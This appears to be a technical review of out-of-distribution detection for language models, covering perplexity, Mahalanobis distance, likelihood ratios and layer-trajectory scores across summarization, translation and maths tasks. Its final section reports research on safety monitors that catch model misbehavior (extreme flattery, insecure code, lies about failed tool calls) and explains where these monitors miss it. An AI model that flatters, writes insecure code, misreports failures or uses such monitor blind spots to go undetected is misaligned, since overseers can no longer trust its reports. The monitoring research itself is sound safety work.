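A generative model of the ID data provides only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between OOD and ID data. In a one-dimensional example, ID data follow a normal distribution centered on 0 and OOD data one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their likelihood under the correct ID model gives an AUROC of 0.86, because that model assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood. A badly wrong model centered far to the left gives 0.92, because its likelihood falls as inputs move to the right.

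The same conflict appeared in real data. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to the features of ImageNet photographs, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the estimated covariances, step by step, with the identity matrix. Out-of-distribution detection improved at every step, so a better model of the training data can be a worse detector.

### Perplexity in summarization and translation

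In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues tested whether the perplexity of generated text can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on BBC articles and gave it texts from other sources. Hofmann and colleagues later ran a similar test that included entropy. The table gives AUROCs for scores calculated from the summaries. Mahalanobis distance here measures how far a summary's hidden representation is from those of the reference summaries.

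| Source of input | Perplexity (Ren) | Mahalanobis (Ren) | Perplexity (Hofmann) | Entropy (Hofmann) | Mahalanobis (Hofmann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Other news publishers | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

In both tests, perplexity was worse than guessing on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of these than of BBC articles. Ren and colleagues note that it often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A model can write a stock phrase with low perplexity whatever the article says, much as fine-tuned models give standard replies to unfamiliar questions.

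The decomposition suggests a more general reason. If a model samples text from its own distribution, q and p are the same, so the KL term is zero and only entropy remains. The perplexity of generated text therefore doesn't measure the mismatch between the model and the input, and can reveal an unfamiliar input only if that input makes the model's output less predictable.

Perplexity did no better in Ren and colleagues' translation test, where a model trained to translate English into French had AUROCs from 0.34 to 0.66 on nine OOD sets. Hofmann and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same training dataset but got very different results. On text about information technology, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.34 in Ren and colleagues' test and 0.91 in Hofmann and colleagues' test. Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs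 for 100,000 with a different optimizer. Whether perplexity is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones may therefore depend on training details unrelated to the input.

Hofmann and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.72 for perplexity, 0.69 for entropy and 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance across eight translation sets. They suggest that uncertainty works better for translation than for summarization because a sentence has fewer valid translations than an article has valid summaries. This fits the idea that aleatoric uncertainty makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, but it doesn't explain why perplexity failed on translation in the earlier test.

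Averaging over several models did not reliably help either. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested ensembles on translation, summarization and question answering. When a model trained to translate English into German received French, most of the ensemble scores did notably worse than guessing. Ensembles also failed completely when a question-answering model trained mostly on English received questions in Russian. The researchers suggest that such an input makes the network fall back on a default distribution based on how common each token is. If every member of an ensemble falls back on the same default, the ensemble appears confident because its members agree.

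### Distance between hidden states

Density methods use a text's hidden representation instead of the output probabilities, and check whether it lies where those of the reference texts are common. Ren and colleagues average the final-layer vectors over the tokens of each text and calculate the Mahalanobis distance of a new text's average from those of a sample of ID texts. They use one mean for all the data, instead of one per class as with classifiers. This adds almost no computation to running the model. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, the distance usually beat the ensembles, which need several passes through a model.

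A text can be far from the mean because of features that vary in all kinds of writing. To correct for this, Ren and colleagues calculate a second distance from a broad background corpus and subtract it from the first. A positive result means the text is closer to general web text than to the ID data. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correction raised the AUROC of the input distance from 0.65 to 0.83. The subtraction could miss a text that is far from both the ID data and the background. For example, a text with a distance of 900 from the ID data and 910 from the background would score −10, which counts as ID.

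None of Ren and colleagues' scores detected legal text as out-of-distribution (OOD) in the translation test, where the best AUROC was 0.51. The legal text came from a different collection than the training data, but it had the highest share of words in common with that data of any test set, at 48.8%. The scores may therefore have been right and the OOD label misleading.

Averaging over tokens can also hide differences between ID and OOD texts. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. Each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Using distances between inputs, it reduced the average FPR@95 for summarization to 4.7%, from 27.8% for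 the next-best method. For translation, its best average was still 70.4%, so it accepted most OOD inputs at that threshold.

Saghir found that some distance scores ranked texts backwards. The scores measured distance from a reference set of ordinary texts, using nine features that describe how representations change between the layers of a language model, mainly one with 0.6 billion parameters. On tweets, with hate speech as the OOD class, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, below the chance level of 0.5. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features contained relevant information.

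This happens because a group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its center plus its spread around that center. For example, in one dimension, if ID texts are centered on the reference with a variance of 1 and OOD texts are centered 0.5 away with a variance of 0.25, the average squared distance is 1 for the ID texts and 0.5 for the OOD texts. Hateful tweets followed this pattern, with a more distant center but a tighter cluster. When Saghir artificially gave the two groups equal spread, AUROC rose to 0.545. The same adjustment made spam harder to detect, so it isn't a general remedy.

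Text length can make a weak detector look strong. One score that Saghir adapted from earlier work separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but only 0.530 among messages of similar length. The distance score, however, detected spam about equally well with and without the adjustment for length.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Likelihood ratios address the problem with perplexity more directly. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probability that a fine-tuned model gives a text with the probability from the pretrained model it started as:

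score = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

A high score means that fine-tuning made the text more probable, which suggests that it resembles the fine-tuning data. The base model has trained on so much text that it can stand in for the missing p(x|OOD) in Bayes' rule. The average score for texts from a source q is

KL(q‖p_base) − KL(q‖p_fine-tuned)

The entropy of the source cancels, so repetitive text no longer automatically scores better. The table continues the earlier example, with the fine-tuned model as p and invented values for the base model.

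| Text | KL divergence from base | KL divergence from fine-tuned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, the fine-tuning domain | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Repetitive machine logs | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Text that both models predict badly | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

The ratio now ranks news and logs correctly. But the third text gets the same score as the news, because fine-tuning happened to improve predictions of it slightly, even though both models predict it poorly. The ratio would also be uninformative if the base model already predicted news perfectly, since fine-tuning could not improve on that.

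Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio is an effective criterion, and use it to detect questions outside the domain of a specialized question-answering system. Once the model is fine-tuned, the method needs no training data, but it does need token probabilities from both models. The ratio measures closeness only to the fine-tuning data, so it can't show whether a text is far from the pretraining corpus.

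### Trajectories for mathematical reasoning

Distances between outputs are poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs when unrelated questions have similar answers. A geometry problem and a counting problem can both have the answer 12, and even different numbers share most of their tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this overlap "pattern collapse". They found that representations of mathematical answers from different fields overlapped heavily, while translations from different domains formed clearer groups.

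They therefore measure how a representation changes across the network's layers. At each layer, they average the vectors of the output tokens and calculate the Mahalanobis distance of this average from the ID examples. The score is the average absolute change in this distance from one layer to the next. If the distances at four successive layers are 10, 12, 11 and 11, the changes are 2, 1 and 0, and the score is 1. If they are 10, 18, 9 and 20, the score is about 9.3, which suggests an OOD input.

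The idea came from an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on a small set of arithmetic problems. After about the 20th of its 32 layers, representations soon stabilized for problems similar to those in the set but kept changing for problems from ten other datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem in support of using trajectories, but it assumes that a text's representations at different layers are independent, whereas in a real network each layer computes its representation from the one before.

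They report that the score outperformed existing methods on mathematical reasoning. But it measures how distance changes across layers, so a text whose distance is 100 at every layer would score zero, the same as one whose distance is 1 at every layer. The method also may not transfer to other kinds of text. When Saghir adapted it to inputs instead of outputs and compared texts of similar length, AUROC was 0.81 for spam but only 0.41 for toxic chats and 0.42 for hate speech.

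### Access to the model and its data

| Method | Access to the model | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or entropy | Token probabilities | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states from one layer | Sample of ID texts |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states from one layer | Sample of ID texts and a background corpus |
| Likelihood ratio | Token probabilities from the base and fine-tuned models | None after fine-tuning |
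| Trajectory score | Hidden states from every layer | Sample of ID texts |

Every method also needs some ID examples to set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. None of these methods works with a service that returns only text.

If a developer doesn't disclose a model's training corpus, outsiders can't calculate how far an input is from the pretraining data. Researchers usually measure its distance from a sample of task data instead. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues used 1,000 examples from each benchmark's training set to fit their density methods, then applied the methods to general-purpose models that they had not fine-tuned on those benchmarks. A large distance in such a test means that the input is unusual for the benchmark, but it is weak evidence of whether the model has seen similar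 text.

### Distance and the quality of answers

*Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (Wang, Moktar and colleagues, November 2025) tested 12 scores with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The results seem to show that probability-based scores work best for familiar data and density-based scores work best for unfamiliar data. The paper treated two reading-comprehension sets as in-distribution. Its out-of-distribution set, ALCUNA, asks about artificial entities made by altering the attributes of real ones, so the answers can't have been in the training corpus.

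The study measured how well the scores identified bad answers within the ID and OOD sets, but did not test whether they could be used to separate ID questions from OOD ones. It used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), for which 0 is no better than chance. The result for ALCUNA depended on who or what graded the answers.

| Grader | PRR of average token entropy | PRR of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
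| Gemma, a language model | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| Vicuna, a language model | −0.16 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap | 0.73 | −0.24 |
| People | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Wang, Moktar and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on Gemma's grades, which they describe as close to human judgment. But with human grades, entropy was the best of the 12 scores on the OOD set. The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure, and the researchers counted this as the best answer, so entropy may have done well partly by detecting refusals. With one model and one OOD set, the study doesn't establish that density methods work better on unfamiliar questions.

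Other tests suggest that density scores are poor at finding wrong answers. Vashurin and colleagues found that most did badly on question answering with two models, of 7 and 12 billion parameters. The exception was a hybrid that also used token probabilities.

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a language model's hidden state after reading a question, where the meaning of the model's answer should lie in an embedding space. Across seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the predicted density separated a model's own answer from an answer to a different question with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99. AUROCs were only 0.52 to 0.62 for separating right answers from wrong ones, which can still be the kind of answer the question calls for, such as an incorrect city in response to a question about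 a city.

### Unfamiliar conversations and safety monitors

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of undisclosed data by training their own monitors on a restricted set of conversations. Their main monitor was a guard model, which classified conversations as safe or unsafe. They tested it on seven kinds of misbehavior missing from its training set, including extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about failed software calls. Similar text may occur in the pretraining data, but they argue that models learn which behavior is acceptable mainly in post-training.

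They then added out-of-distribution (OOD) scores to the guard model's output, with a threshold that flagged 1% of safe in-distribution conversations. The table gives results for monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The last column shows the share of harmless conversations flagged after machine translation into Swahili.

| Monitor | Misbehavior caught, average | Harmless Swahili flagged |
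|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Same, with 20 Swahili examples in the reference data | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Both scores helped, but the monitor still missed most of the misbehavior. Perplexity worked best when many tokens were unusual, as in flattering replies. A lie about a failed call may involve only a few unusual tokens, which barely raise the average surprisal. If 990 tokens have a surprisal of 2 bits each and 10 have a surprisal of 10 bits each, the average is 2.08 bits, hardly different from that of an ordinary conversation. Even with Mahalanobis distance, the monitor caught only 1.8% of the insecure code.

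The monitor flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations. This is a success at OOD detection, because the reference data contained no Swahili, but it would make the monitor useless to Swahili speakers. Adding 20 examples removed most of these false alarms without reducing the average share of misbehavior caught. This fix works only if someone notices the false alarms and confirms that the conversations are harmless, and another unfamiliar language could cause the same problem.
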